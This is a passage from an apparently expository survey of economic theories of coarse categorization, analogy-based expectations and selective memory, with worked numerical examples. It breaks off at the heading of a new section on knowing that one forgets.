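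Fryer and Jackson also cite the résumé experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, but employers who never read the second half of a black applicant's résumé would respond in the same way. Asking employers about an applicant's qualifications right after they looked at the résumé would help distinguish coarse categorization from inattention, because only those who had read it could answer.

### Messages that carry an association

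Coarse categories also let other people influence what someone believes. Mullainathan, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2008), in *Coarse Thinking and Persuasion*, discuss a shampoo whose makers advertised that it contained silk. The shampoo did contain silk, but a company spokesman conceded that silk does nothing for hair. The advertisement could still persuade people who had learned from clothes that silk is a sign of quality and applied the same rule to shampoo.

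The arithmetic is the same as for the lender's forecasts. Suppose silk makes a scarf worth $20 more and a shampoo worth nothing more, but a shopper has a single expectation of what silk adds to any product. If scarves account for 80 percent of her experience with silk, she expects it to add $16. She is then willing to pay $16 too much for silk in a shampoo and $4 too little for silk in a scarf. A coarse thinker therefore over-reacts to a message where it is uninformative and under-reacts where it is informative, whereas someone who was merely gullible would over-react in both cases.

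A message can also change the category that people use. In *A Cognitive Theory of Reasoning and Choice*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2026) propose that people decide what to attend to by comparing the current problem with problems they have solved before. New data may then have no effect on their choices if they keep the problem in the same category, while an irrelevant change in context can make them move it to another category and choose differently. So a seller may gain more by changing what a product reminds people of than by telling them more about it.

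### Coarse beliefs about a single question

A person can also think coarsely about a single question without lumping situations together. *Coarse Bayesian Updating* (Jakobsen, 2025) describes someone who moves only among a limited set of beliefs, each representing a range of possible probabilities. When evidence arrives, this person works out which range contains the probability given by Bayes' rule and adopts the belief that represents that range.

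Suppose the lender can think only that an applicant is unlikely to be safe (20 percent), as likely as not (50 percent) or likely to be safe (80 percent). She uses 20 for anything below 40, 50 for anything from 40 to 60, and 80 for anything above 60. If she starts at 50, she responds to favourable evidence as follows:

| Answer by Bayes' rule | Her belief | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 50 | None |
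| 65 | 80 | Too strong |
| 80 | 80 | Correct |
| 95 | 80 | Too weak |

The theory thus predicts that the same person will under-react to some evidence and over-react to other evidence, depending on where it falls. She would under-react to everything only if each representative belief lay at the edge of its range nearest her starting point, which Jakobsen regards as unusual. Jakobsen cites a 2019 survey of experiments by Benjamin, which found that under-reaction was the most common bias. This finding is consistent with the theory if people under-react only on average, but it would count against the typical version if the same individuals under-reacted to every kind of evidence.

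Whether experience corrects her depends on whether she remembers the evidence itself or only her latest belief. Suppose she receives a series of reports, each 1.4 times as likely if the applicant is safe. After one report, Bayes' rule raises the probability from 50 to 58 percent, which is not enough to move her from 50. If she forgets each report before the next arrives, she stays at 50 no matter how many she receives. If she remembers the first two, together they imply 66 percent, and she moves to 80. But even if she remembers every report, she will never go above 80, however strong the evidence.

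When she keeps only her latest belief, the order of the evidence also matters. Suppose one report doubles the odds that the applicant is safe and another halves them. The two cancel out, so she should stay at 50. If the good report comes first, she moves to 80, and the bad one is then too weak to change her belief. If the bad report comes first, she ends at 20. First impressions also last in Rabin and Schrag's theory of confirmatory bias, but in that theory people misread the evidence, while she reads each report correctly and loses information when she rounds her belief.

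Mullainathan described a similar way of changing one's mind in a 2002 working paper on categorical thinking. People in that model ignore news that leaves them in the same category and overreact to news that moves them to another. According to Jakobsen, even when the evidence exactly supports a belief they are able to hold, they may adopt a different one. Jakobsen's learner always adopts the supported belief in such cases. In the table, for example, she moves to 80 percent when the evidence points to exactly 80.

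### Ignoring weak evidence

*Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (Compte, 2023) develops Compte's earlier work with Andrew Postlewaite on people who ignore weak evidence. In the model, a person deciding between two theories keeps a mental score that starts at zero and ranges from −K to K. Evidence for one theory raises the score by one and evidence for the other lowers it by one, however strong the evidence is. When the score is s, she multiplies her initial odds by d^s, where d measures how much she trusts the score.

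Ignoring weak evidence usually helps her. A weak signal is almost as likely to point in the wrong direction as in the right one, so counting it mostly adds noise to the score. Compte assumes that she chooses d and the threshold below which she ignores signals so that they serve her well on average over many questions. She cannot adjust them to each question, so they will mislead her on some.

Many nurses in maternity wards believe that more babies arrive at full moon. Suppose one of them compares the theory that a full moon raises the chance of a crowded night from 5 to 10 percent with the truth that it has no effect. A crowded night at full moon is twice as likely under the lunar theory, so it is strong evidence for it. A quiet night at full moon is only weak evidence against the theory, because it is just 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, times as likely if the moon has no effect. If she ignores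 evidence with a likelihood ratio below 1.5, she records only the crowded nights, which all support the theory.

After 100 full moons, or about eight years, she can expect to have seen five crowded nights and 95 quiet ones. By Bayes' rule, this makes the odds about 5 to 1 against a lunar effect. But if K and d are both 2 and she starts with even odds, she thinks the odds are 4 to 1 in favour. More years on the ward will not help, because some full moons will keep coinciding with crowded nights whether or not the moon has any effect.

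Confirmatory bias could also preserve the nurse's belief in the moon theory once she held it, but it would equally preserve a sceptical colleague's disbelief. Compte's theory predicts that the sceptic will gradually move towards believing the moon theory too. More generally, it predicts that people are prone to false beliefs that rare events strongly support and frequent events weakly contradict, whatever they thought at first. A sophisticated learner avoids this error because she knows that the evidence she records would favour the moon theory even if it were false. A nurse who reviews several years of nights together also avoids it, because the combined evidence against the moon theory is strong enough to pass her threshold.

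The theory also implies that she under-reacts to the weakest evidence, by ignoring it, and to the strongest, by counting it as a single point. She may over-react to evidence that only just passes the threshold. As Jakobsen notes, Thaler reported in 2021 that people over-react to weak signals and under-react to strong ones, so the findings on weak evidence do not clearly support the theory. But a signal that someone has just received and must respond to may be harder to ignore than a quiet night is for a nurse, so a fair test would let people choose what to record.

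### Can categories explain any error?

There are 9,330 ways to sort ten situations into three categories. An economist who picked one after seeing a person's mistakes could explain many of those mistakes, but this would be little evidence that the person sorts situations that way.

Theories that derive the categories leave less room for this, but they still need judgments about what makes situations similar. If Fryer and Jackson's employer gave skill twice as much weight as race, merging the black workers would add 10 instead of 5 to the variation within categories, while merging the low-skilled workers would still add 9. She would then merge the low-skilled workers and recognise skill in black and white workers alike, so the predicted discrimination against skilled black workers would disappear. In *Categorization in Games*, Jehiel and Mohlin (2025) require each category to contain enough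 observations unless its members are too dissimilar. They attribute people's sense of similarity to psychological and cultural factors outside the situation, so an economist who follows them has to measure similarity in another setting first.

Some studies use categories that already existed, not ones devised to explain people's beliefs. Gödker (2021), in *Categorization and Learning from Financial Information*, tested Mullainathan's predictions about over-reaction and under-reaction in an investment setting and found that grouping information by prominent categories such as industries can affect people's beliefs and investments. Data from real markets are harder to interpret. Stocks in the same category tend to move together, which could be because investors apply news about one company to all the others, but also because the companies have the same customers and costs.

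Jakobsen shows that people's beliefs can contradict the theory of coarse beliefs even if the economist is free to choose the ranges and their representatives. The theory predicts that if two pieces of evidence each lead a person to the same belief, then learning only that she has received one or the other will lead her there too. It also predicts that if she sometimes settles on 80, evidence that points to exactly 80 will take her to 80. Finally, it predicts that evidence with the same relative likelihoods will have the same effect, whatever its wording.

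The urn and taxicab problems break this last rule, because the same numbers led to opposite errors under different wording. The new wording may have led people to put the problem in a different category, as the 2026 theory of Bordalo and colleagues allows. But a switch of category could explain any change in an answer, so it needs separate evidence.

To get that evidence, an experimenter could ask people to sort situations into categories and then make a forecast for each situation. The experimenter would then give them news about one situation and ask for new forecasts for all of them. If people keep one expectation per category, their forecasts should change by the same amount for every situation in the same category as the one in the news, and stay the same for the rest.

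## How people group the behaviour of others

The lender's coarse forecasts do not change how employees or the self-employed repay, but when people deal with others who respond to them, a coarse expectation can change the behaviour it describes. Jehiel (2005) introduced a way to analyse such cases in *Analogy-based expectation equilibrium*. Each player sorts the points at which others act into groups called analogy classes. She learns only how others behave on average in each class, expects that average everywhere in the class, and chooses whatever would be best if she were right. In an analogy-based expectation equilibrium, every player does this, and the averages are those the players' choices produce.

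### Expecting the average everywhere

Suppose a builder decides before each job whether to book an electrician. Half of her jobs are large and half are small. Electricians always turn up for large jobs, which pay well, and never for small ones. A booking earns her $300 if the electrician turns up and costs her $100 in delays if not. If she groups both kinds of job together, she expects electricians to turn up half the time for either. A booking then seems worth $100 on average, so she books for every job. She gains $300 on each large job and loses $100 on each small one, an average of $100 per job. If she kept the two kinds apart, she would book only for large jobs and average $150.

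The same belief can also make her too cautious. If a kept appointment earned $100 and a missed one cost $300, she would never book, and would again earn $50 less per job than she could.

In general, if play reaches situation s with probability P(s), and others take some action there with probability σ(s), the player expects that action throughout the class with probability

β = Σ P(s) σ(s) / Σ P(s)

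where both sums cover the situations in the class.

In games with many turns, players who expect the other player's average behaviour at every turn can sustain cooperation that standard theory rules out. Suppose two people alternate for 20 turns, and at each turn the mover can take the money or pass. Whoever takes at turn n gets n + 1 dollars and the other gets n − 1. If nobody takes, the first player gets $22 and the second $20. The second player should therefore take at turn 20, so the first should take at turn 19. By the same reasoning, repeated back to turn 1, the first player should take $2 immediately.

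Now suppose each player puts all of the other's turns in one class, and both pass until turn 20, when the second player takes. The second player passes at nine of ten turns, so the first player expects a 90 percent chance of a pass at every turn, including the last. At turn 19 she can take $20, but passing seems worth 0.9 × 22 + 0.1 × 19, or $21.70. She passes and gets $19. Her mistake costs her a dollar at that turn, but both players end up with far more than if they had reasoned correctly from the start. *Analogy-based expectation equilibrium* offers this as a new explanation of why people pass for so long in such games.

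Players' beliefs can also affect how often a situation arises. Suppose a busker chooses between the harbour and the station. A better-known rival sees where she goes and always plays at the other place. She earns money only if they play at the same place, $30 at the harbour or $10 at the station. She knows how often her rival plays at each, but assumes that this does not depend on where she goes. If she always went to one place, her rival would always be at the other, and she would expect to earn more there. In the only equilibrium, she goes to the harbour three-quarters of the time and her rival is there the other quarter. She therefore expects $7.50 at either place, but earns nothing because they never play at the same place.

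This game is a version of one in Jehiel (2026), *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*. The builder's total earnings match her expectations, but the busker's don't, and a real busker would probably notice within a week. Jehiel mainly has in mind people who play once and rely on statistics about earlier players, so the theory suits newcomers better than people who can check their beliefs against their own earnings.

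### The average as a best fit

If the builder assumes that electricians are equally reliable on all jobs, her model has a single unknown, the probability p that an electrician turns up. The truth is 1 for half of the jobs and 0 for the other half, so the average divergence of p from the truth is

−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

Suppose a person's model gives an action the same probability p in every situation in a class, and others take that action half the time across the class. The average negative log-likelihood, using natural logarithms, is 0.693 at p = 0.5 and 0.714 at p = 0.4 or 0.6, and p = 0.5 fits best. For any class, the best-fitting probability is the average of the true probabilities, weighted by how often each situation arises. Jehiel points out that an analogy-based expectation equilibrium is therefore what results when players learn with models in which behaviour cannot vary within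 a class.

Jehiel prefers a different interpretation, in which the builder has heard only that electricians keep half of their appointments. Many patterns would produce that figure, including the true one, and she adopts the simplest. A sophisticated learner would keep the others in mind. The two interpretations predict different responses to a full record of appointments for each kind of job. If the builder lacked only the details, she can correct her error, but if her model rules out any difference between jobs, she will still believe that electricians keep half of their appointments for every kind of job.

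### Neglecting what others know

Jehiel and Koessler (2008), in *Revisiting games of incomplete information with analogy-based expectations*, extended the theory to games in which players have private information. In the special case where each player treats all situations that look the same to her as one class, the theory gives the fully cursed equilibrium that Eyster and Rabin proposed in 2005, in which people neglect the link between what others do and what those others know.

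The buyer of used goods makes this mistake when she bids 35, because she knows how often owners accept each bid but thinks owners of good and poor items accept equally often. Her other mistake, bidding 13.3 because she judges all items by those she has bought, is also an analogy-based expectation equilibrium. To show this, Jehiel treats chance as an extra player who reveals the quality after each sale, and assumes that the buyer puts all sales in one class, whatever the price.

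| What the buyer groups together | Bid | True profit per offer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 2.00 |
| Owners of items of every quality | 35 | 0.88 |
| Sales at every price | 13.3 | 1.78 |

Eyster and Rabin also allow for partial neglect. A partially cursed player's belief about others is χ times the average behaviour plus 1 − χ times the true behaviour. The buyer then bids

(20 + 50χ) / (1 + χ)

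which is 30 when χ is one half. Eyster and Rabin report that any χ between 0 and 0.6 fits all the experiments they analysed better than the standard theory does. Jehiel objects that a buyer could form this mixed belief only if she already knew how owners of each quality behave, and in that case she would have no reason to mix it with anything. *The partially cursed and the analogy-based expectation equilibrium* (2009) shows that partial neglect also corresponds to a grouping, but in an enlarged version of the game, and Jehiel sees no natural kind of feedback that would lead people to group situations that way.

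### Who chooses the classes

The buyer's two groupings lead to opposite errors, so an economist who can choose the grouping after seeing her bid can explain either error. According to *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (2020), most applications take the grouping as given. Esponda and Pouzo make the related point that the definitions of both this equilibrium and cursed equilibrium impose the bias without deriving it from a learning process.

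The theory still rules out some behaviour. The builder can only separate the two kinds of job or merge them, and under either grouping she would not book electricians only for small jobs.

One reply to the criticism is that the feedback people receive often determines the classes. If a trade association publishes one reliability figure for all electricians, an economist can infer the builder's grouping from that figure. Huck and colleagues, including Jehiel, tested this idea in 2011. Participants played two different games equally often. Some saw separate figures for how people in the other role had played each game, and others saw only the combined figures. The participants' choices were largely in line with the theory.

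In 2016, Danz and colleagues told players the overall rate of passing in a game like the 20-turn game. The players' behaviour was closer to the analogy-based prediction than to the standard one.

These experiments show that people take an average at face value when they have no other information, but the experimenters had done the grouping for them. Huck and colleagues also gave some participants raw records of past play. When the records were hard to process, participants in some cases behaved as if they had combined the two games. This is better evidence that people group situations themselves. But two games can be combined in only one way, so the study can't show which groups people form when several are possible, as Jehiel acknowledges.

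Another reply is to derive the classes from the amount of data. Jehiel and Mohlin do this for games, using the trade-off between bias and variance that Mohlin applied to a single learner.

If every situation keeps arising, their approach eventually puts each in its own class, and players end up in a standard equilibrium. A coarse class lasts only if it includes situations that players seldom or never reach. In the game with 20 turns, the players reach every turn, so the first player should eventually learn that the last turn is different.

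### When grouping changes the behaviour

In *Endogenous Clustering and Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium*, Jehiel and Weber (2025) model errors that can last even with unlimited data. Players sort situations into classes, and the number of classes is fixed because people can keep only a few things in mind. Each situation goes into the class whose average behaviour is closest to how others behave in that situation. Statisticians cluster data in much the same way, but here the grouping can change the data, because players act on their groupings and others respond.

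An earlier draft, *Calibrated Clustering and Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium* (Jehiel and Weber, 2023), describes employers who can tell three types of worker apart but group them into only two classes. Steady workers always work hard, idle workers never do, and responsive workers work hard only if an inspection is likely enough. Employers inspect if they expect shirking to be frequent enough.

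No single grouping is stable here. If all employers group responsive workers with idle ones, they expect shirking and inspect. The responsive workers then work hard, which makes them look like steady workers. If employers regroup them with the steady workers, the inspections stop and the responsive workers start to shirk. Grouping steady and idle workers together is also unstable because, except by coincidence, at least one of these types behaves more like the responsive workers than like the average of its own class. Jehiel and Weber call such groupings self-repelling.

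Employers settle into a stable mixture of groupings rather than a single one. Suppose 40 percent of workers are steady, 40 percent are idle and 20 percent are responsive. Responsive workers prefer to work hard if the chance of inspection is above 60 percent, and employers inspect if they expect shirking more than half of the time. In equilibrium, responsive workers shirk half of the time, so they are equally similar to the other two types. Sixty percent of employers group them with idle workers, expect them to shirk 83 percent of the time, and inspect. The others group them with steady workers, expect them to shirk 17 percent of the time, and don't inspect. Small errors in what an employer has observed are enough to determine which grouping she uses. Jehiel and Weber suggest that this could help explain why employers have different opinions of the same minority group.

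Other groupings are self-attractive, meaning they produce the behaviour that justifies them. Suppose two shops compete in three towns where the natural prices are $10, $15 and $20. In each town, each shop sets its price at 10 percent of the natural price plus 90 percent of the price it expects from its rival. If both owners group the middle town with the cheap one, they expect $12.50 in both, and charge $12.25 in the cheap town and $12.75 in the middle one. If they group it with the expensive town, they expect $17.50 in both, and charge $17.25 in the middle town and $17.75 in the expensive one. Either way, the towns they group together end up with similar prices, so the owners see no reason to change the grouping, even though it determines the price in the middle town.

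Jehiel and Weber find that self-attraction is typical when each player wants to move in the same direction as the other, as in price competition, and self-repulsion when each wants to move in the opposite direction, as when firms choose how much to produce. Experiments could test the prediction that people who see the same data should disagree about how to group it when players want to move in opposite directions. When players want to move in the same direction, people may agree on a grouping that differs from one community to the next. The theory takes the number of classes as given, but *Machine-Learning to Trust* (2025) lets it vary by trading it off against prediction error.

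### One value for a whole category of choices

A person who plays a game repeatedly may simply remember how well each kind of choice has turned out for her, without trying to predict others. Jehiel and Satpathy (2024), in *Learning to Choose with Categories*, study this as coarse Q-learning, named after a method by which machines learn from trial and error. The learner values each category at her average experience with it. She usually picks the available category with the highest value, but occasionally tries another.

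In their example, a diner thinks of wine only as Bordeaux or Chianti. A third of restaurants offer both, a third only Bordeaux and a third only Chianti. Where both are available, Bordeaux gives her 2 units of enjoyment and Chianti 1. Where only one is available, it gives her z units, whichever it is. She should therefore choose Bordeaux where both are available.

Suppose z is 0. If she favours Bordeaux, she drinks it both where it is good and where it is the only choice, so its value averages 1. She drinks Chianti almost only where she has no alternative, so its value is close to 0. But if she starts out favouring Chianti, its value settles at about 0.5 and Bordeaux's near 0, so she keeps choosing the worse wine. Her first impressions can determine which habit she ends up with. With the bad habit, she gets a third of a unit less value per dinner.

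Now suppose z is 11/3, perhaps because restaurants that specialise in one region choose their wines well. She now drinks more of the poorer wines in whichever category she favours, so its value falls towards that of the other. Both values approach 3, and she chooses Bordeaux in only two-thirds of the restaurants that offer both. She ends up indifferent between the two categories even though one is better every time she has a choice, and she loses a ninth of a unit per dinner as a result.

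With three or more categories, her values may never settle. Suppose the wines in category B are good at restaurants where the alternative is A and poor where the alternative is C. When she favours A, she misses B's good wines, so she values B less and begins to prefer C to B. She then avoids B's poor wines too, and her value for B recovers. She returns to B, drinks the poor wines again, and the cycle repeats. Jehiel and Satpathy prove that such cycles can continue forever, even though the wines and restaurants never change.

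Weighting her experiences better would not always help. Suppose half her choices are between A, worth 0.6, and C, worth 1, and the other half are between B, worth 0.4, and C, now worth 0. The best choices are C in the first case and B in the second, which would earn her 0.7 on average. Because she gives C a single value, she would make both choices only if she ranked B above C and C above A. But A always gives her more than B, so any sensible estimate ranks A above B. Coarse Q-learning leads her to choose A and B, for an average of 0.5.

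An online shop can exploit this kind of learning. Suppose its own brand covers a good product worth 8 to the customer and a poor one worth 2, offered equally often, while a competitor's product is always worth 6 and shopping elsewhere is worth 5.5. A customer who knew these values would never buy the poor product. But if the shop hides the competitor's product only when offering its own good one, a customer who assigns one value to the whole brand will buy the good product each time. Her experience with it raises the value she assigns to the brand until she also buys the poor product half the time it is offered, even though she can see the competitor's better one. Her purchases from the brand are then worth 6 on average, the same as the competitor's product, so she has no reason from experience to prefer either.

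## What selective recall does to beliefs in the long run

A person who has noticed everything relevant and kept different situations apart can still form wrong beliefs if she recalls some experiences more easily than others. The coin observer who recalls every head but only half of the tails is a simple case. Fudenberg and colleagues work out what such a person eventually believes if she keeps learning and acting indefinitely. Their learner starts with a correct model, so any lasting error about what she does and sees comes from her memory.

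### Fitting what comes to mind

In each period, the learner observes a situation s, chooses an action a and sees an outcome y. Together, these form an experience (s, a, y). The true probability of each outcome, p*(y), depends only on the situation and the action. The memory function m(s, a, y) is the probability that she recalls a past experience of that kind when she makes a decision, and it can also depend on her current situation.

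She recalls or forgets each past period at random, independently of the others and anew each time, so she may remember tomorrow a dinner she has forgotten today. She forgets experiences but does not invent or alter them. She is a naive learner, and before every decision she forms her beliefs from scratch, using only the experiences she recalls at that moment. She then takes the action that looks best for the current period and never experiments just to learn more.

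Fudenberg (2024), in *Selective Memory*, sets out the simplest case, in which the situation never changes. Suppose the action doesn't change either. After t periods, outcome y has occurred about t × p*(y) times, and the learner recalls about t × m(y)p*(y) of them. A candidate distribution p gives each of these a probability of p(y), so the logarithm of the probability it gives to everything she recalls is about

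t × Σ m(y) p*(y) log p(y)

where the sum covers all the outcomes. By the same reasoning as in Berk's result, her beliefs concentrate, as t grows, on the candidates that maximize Σ m(s,a,y) p*(y) log p(y). When there are several situations, she in effect adds up their sums, weighted by how often each situation arises.

If her model contains every possible distribution, the best fit simply matches the shares she recalls:

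p(y) = m(y) p*(y) / Σ m(z) p*(z)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all outcomes z. For the coin, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or two-thirds.

### Whether behaviour settles

In a selective-memory equilibrium, the learner's beliefs are confined to these best fits, and her actions are optimal given those beliefs. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if her behaviour settles down, it settles at such an equilibrium.

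The proof is by contradiction. Suppose she settled on some other way of behaving. She would keep adding the experiences it produces, and the number she recalled would grow without limit. On any one day she might recall an odd selection of them, but the chance of a selection that is far from representative shrinks exponentially as experiences accumulate, fast enough that such days eventually stop occurring. Her beliefs would then concentrate on the best fits. By assumption, her behaviour is not optimal under any belief confined to those, so she would change it, which contradicts the supposition that she had settled on it.

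People may also never settle on one action. An online appendix by Fudenberg and colleagues gives an example equivalent to someone betting every day on rain or dry weather, where it rains on 30 percent of days. She recalls every bet she lost but only one in a hundred of those she won. If she always bet on rain, nearly all the days she recalled would be dry, and she would put the chance of rain at 0.4 percent. If she always bet on dry weather, she would put it at 97.7 percent. Either belief would make her switch bets, so neither habit can last. She drifts towards betting on rain about 30 percent of the time, the share at which she recalls as many rainy days as dry ones. She wins 58 percent of her bets, when she could win 70 percent by always betting on dry weather.

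If the bettor instead remembers wins better than losses, she can keep betting on either rain or dry weather indefinitely. Psychologists have found that people sometimes remember their choices better when they turned out well, and connect this with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. Suppose the bettor recalls every win but only one loss in a hundred. If she always bets on rain, she comes to put its chance at 97.7 percent and keeps betting on it, though she loses seven bets out of ten. If she always bets on dry weather, she becomes similarly sure of it, and in this case she is making the better bet.

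Fudenberg and colleagues show that a learner's beliefs are certain to converge if the same candidate best fits what she recalls, whatever she does. Her behaviour converges too if that candidate makes a single action best in each situation. She must also have some chance of recalling something about every action in every situation. Her actions don't change which candidate fits best if she correctly believes that they don't affect the outcomes, and if how well she recalls an outcome doesn't depend on what she did at the time. The bettor meets the first requirement, because she knows that she can't influence the weather, but not the second, because her memory of the weather depends on her bet.

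### Forgetting everything equally

If the learner recalls every experience with the same probability, that probability multiplies every term in the sum and doesn't change the best fit. Someone who recalls a tenth of her experiences needs about ten times as many to learn as much as someone who recalls everything, but she ends up with the same beliefs. This argument holds only if the number of recalled experiences keeps growing. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2026) show in *Limited Memory, Learning, and Stochastic Choice* that beliefs never settle if the learner only ever recalls a handful of experiences.

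Even a perfect memory does not guarantee good decisions. A person who remembers everything will learn the consequences of what she does, but she may stay wrong about things she avoids. Forgetting can occasionally help her correct these errors.

Suppose a diner knows that her usual restaurant serves a good meal 60 percent of the time. She correctly expects a new restaurant to be better; it serves a good meal 70 percent of the time. But her first three meals there are bad, so she concludes that it is worse. If she remembered all three, she would never go back. If she recalls each with probability one-half, she forgets all three on one evening in eight, and then she tries the new restaurant again. Fudenberg and colleagues show that in examples of this kind, the learner cannot permanently give up the better option after a finite number of tries.

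### Remembering one's successes

Memory does lasting harm when it favours some outcomes over others. Suppose someone regularly takes a test of her intelligence, which she passes with probability p*. She always recalls a pass but recalls a failure only with probability f. In the long run, she believes that her chance of passing is

p = p* / (p* + (1 − p*) f)

If someone passes half her tests, remembers every pass, and remembers each failure with probability 0.8, then passes make up 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or 5/9, of the tests she remembers. In the long run she comes to believe that 5/9 is her pass rate, even though her prior allowed for the true rate of one-half. Nothing she remembers contradicts this belief.

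The error is only about six percentage points, but it can matter when a decision is close. Suppose that before each test she can pay $53 for a ticket that returns $100 if she passes. She expects to gain about $2.60 each time but loses $3 on average, and she keeps buying tickets forever. A real person might notice the losses in her bank balance, but the example leaves out evidence like this, which doesn't depend on remembering individual tests.

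The same selective memory misleads some people more than others. With f still at 0.8, someone who passes 10 percent of the time believes she passes 12 percent of the time, and someone who passes 90 percent believes she passes 92 percent. People of middling ability overrate themselves the most, because they have many failures to forget and many passes to remember instead. If f fell to 0.5, someone who passes half the time would believe she passes two-thirds of the time.

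Fudenberg and colleagues prove a more general version for tests with many possible scores. If one person's memory is biased more strongly toward high scores than another's, she thinks she is at least as likely to reach any given score as the other person thinks he is. If higher scores also make bolder actions more worthwhile, she acts at least as boldly as he does.

### Underrating a co-worker

An inflated view of herself can also distort her view of other people. Suppose she does a share w of the work on a series of projects with a colleague. Each project succeeds with probability wp* + (1 − w)q*, where p* measures her ability and q* measures her colleague's. She knows this formula but neither ability. Her memory of a period depends on her result in that period's test, which is unrelated to whether the project succeeded, so she remembers the share of successful projects correctly.

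Getting that share right leads her to a mistake about her colleague. If she is as good as she thinks, the projects should have gone better than they did, and the only explanation open to her is that her colleague is worse than q*. She comes to believe that his ability is

q = q* − (w / (1 − w)) (p − p*)

If both have a true ability of 50 percent and share the work equally, she rates herself at 56 percent and him at 44 percent. If she does 80 percent of the work, she rates him at 28 percent, because with a smaller share he has to be worse to account for the same disappointing results.

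Selective recall could help explain why people overrate themselves relative to others as well as in absolute terms. Fudenberg and colleagues cite a survey in which 94 percent of college professors thought they were better than their average colleague. But Benoît and Dubra showed in 2011 that rational people can give answers like these too.

The prediction also depends on what she forgets. If she forgot failed projects as readily as failed tests, she would think that 56 percent of the projects had succeeded. She would then have no disappointment to explain and would rate her colleague at 56 percent, as highly as herself. People may well find joint successes almost as flattering as their own, so we would have to ask them how the joint work went to know whether selective recall leads them to underrate their colleagues.

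### Delegating less and less

So far the division of labour has been fixed. If she chooses how much to delegate, her low opinion of her colleague affects the results she judges him by. Suppose an uneven split causes friction, so she does half the work plus half a percentage point for every point by which she rates herself above him. Since the two are equally able, an even split would be best.

When she recalls 80 percent of her failures, the damage is limited. She ends up doing about 56 percent of the work and rating her colleague at 43 percent. When she recalls only half of them, she rates herself at 67 percent, and her opinion of him collapses. Suppose she starts out with a correct view of him and keeps to each division of the work long enough for recent projects to dominate what she recalls:

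| | Her share of the work | Her resulting view of his ability |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 58% | 27% |
| After one change | 70% | 11% |
| After two changes | 78% | 0% |
| In the long run | 82% | 0% |

In the end she believes that he contributes nothing. Even that does not fully explain why so many projects fail, so she lowers her opinion of herself slightly, to 64 percent.

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, had already analysed this kind of spiral in people who start out overconfident. They showed that in a broad class of situations, learning takes an overconfident person further from the truth and lowers her performance. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports an experiment in which biased participants' beliefs became more mistaken as they learned, and letting them gather more information sometimes made things worse.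 This supports the claim that overconfidence leads people to blame something else, but it doesn't show whether the overconfidence came from selective memory.

### Recalling similar situations

People tend to recall past situations that resemble the present one. Someone in a low mood thinks of other times when she felt low, and professional forecasters give extra weight to periods when the economy looked as it does now, provided they lived through them. Fudenberg and colleagues find that this doesn't distort the long-run beliefs of a learner with a correct model, as long as her recall depends only on how similar the situations are. Within each situation, she then recalls good and bad outcomes at the same rate, so she remembers the correct share of each. The true distribution fits best in every situation, so it doesn't matter which situations get the most weight.

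Selective recall does matter if the lender's model is wrong. A lender who assumes that all working applicants repay at the same rate expects 75 percent from everyone, when the true rates are 90 percent for employees and 60 percent for the self-employed. If she recalls 90 percent of her past loans to people like the current applicant and 30 percent of her loans to the other group, she expects 82.5 percent from an employee and 67.5 percent from a self-employed applicant. Her errors are half as large because her recall partly separates two groups that her model treats as one. With other wrong models, this kind of recall might make her errors larger.

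The harmless case also requires that the present situation never make good outcomes easier to recall than bad ones. Kőszegi, Loewenstein and Murooka proposed in 2021 that people in a good mood remember their successes better, and that their mood depends on how successful they think they are. Suppose someone who succeeds half the time recalls all her successes and half her failures when she is cheerful, and the reverse when she is gloomy. She then thinks she succeeds two-thirds of the time when cheerful and a third of the time when gloomy, and each belief sustains the mood that produced it. Fudenberg and colleagues show that this theory is a special case of theirs.

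### Extreme experiences

A stock-market crash is easier to remember than a month of ordinary trading. Suppose a learner with this kind of memory chooses between $2.50 for certain and a lottery that pays $0, $4 or $8 with equal probability. Her satisfaction from an amount of money is the square root of that amount, which makes her moderately averse to risk. She remembers every extreme result ($0 or $8) but only one in ten of the $4 results.

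| Result | True chance | Chance of recalling it | Chance as it seems to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 33% | 100% | 48% |
| $4 | 33% | 10% | 5% |
| $8 | 33% | 100% | 48% |

With an accurate memory, she would value the lottery as much as a certain $2.59 and choose it. Her selective memory makes it seem worth only $2.08, so she can't settle on it. She is right that it pays $4 on average, but she overestimates its risk. Someone who cared only about the average would be unaffected.

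Fudenberg and colleagues prove that for any symmetric lottery, this bias never leads a risk-averse person to settle on a gamble she would reject with an accurate memory. They suggest that the bias may help explain why investors demand much higher returns from shares than from safe assets. Standard theories can explain a gap that large only by assuming that investors are implausibly afraid of risk. The proof gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and it may not apply to real assets, whose returns need not be symmetric.

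A lopsided lottery can produce the opposite effect. Suppose a ticket pays $100 1 percent of the time and nothing otherwise, and a buyer remembers every win but only half of her losses. She thinks she wins almost 2 percent of the time, so a ticket worth $1 on average seems worth nearly $2.

As evidence, Fudenberg and colleagues cite studies in which people with better working memory, or higher scores on related tests of ability, were less averse to risk. This support is weak because working memory is the capacity to hold things in mind for a short time, while the theory concerns which events people can recall after months or years. People who score well on such tests may also just be better at working out what a gamble is worth.

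### Rare experiences

People may also remember an event because it is unusual, whatever its size. Suppose the probability of recalling an outcome is h(p*(y)), where h is a decreasing function, so that rarer outcomes are easier to recall. Putting this in place of m(y) in the formula for the best fit gives

p(y) = p*(y) h(p*(y)) / Σ p*(z) h(p*(z))

If an outcome with a probability of 0.1 is recalled 90 percent of the time, and one with a probability of 0.9 is recalled half of the time, they are recalled in the ratio 0.09 to 0.45. The rare outcome then seems to have a probability of about 0.17 and the common one about 0.83. The formula printed in *Selective-Memory Equilibrium* leaves out the factor p*(y), the outcome's true probability, apparently by mistake. Without it, the rare outcome would seem more likely than the common one, with a probability of 0.64.

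Overweighting small probabilities is a central assumption of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 account of how people choose between risky options. Selective memory could explain this overweighting, but only for probabilities that people learn from their own experience. Yet experiments have often found that people give rare events too little weight when they learn the probabilities this way. In their 2026 paper, Fudenberg and colleagues attribute this to people recalling so few experiences that rare ones are usually missing.

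### Knowing that one forgets

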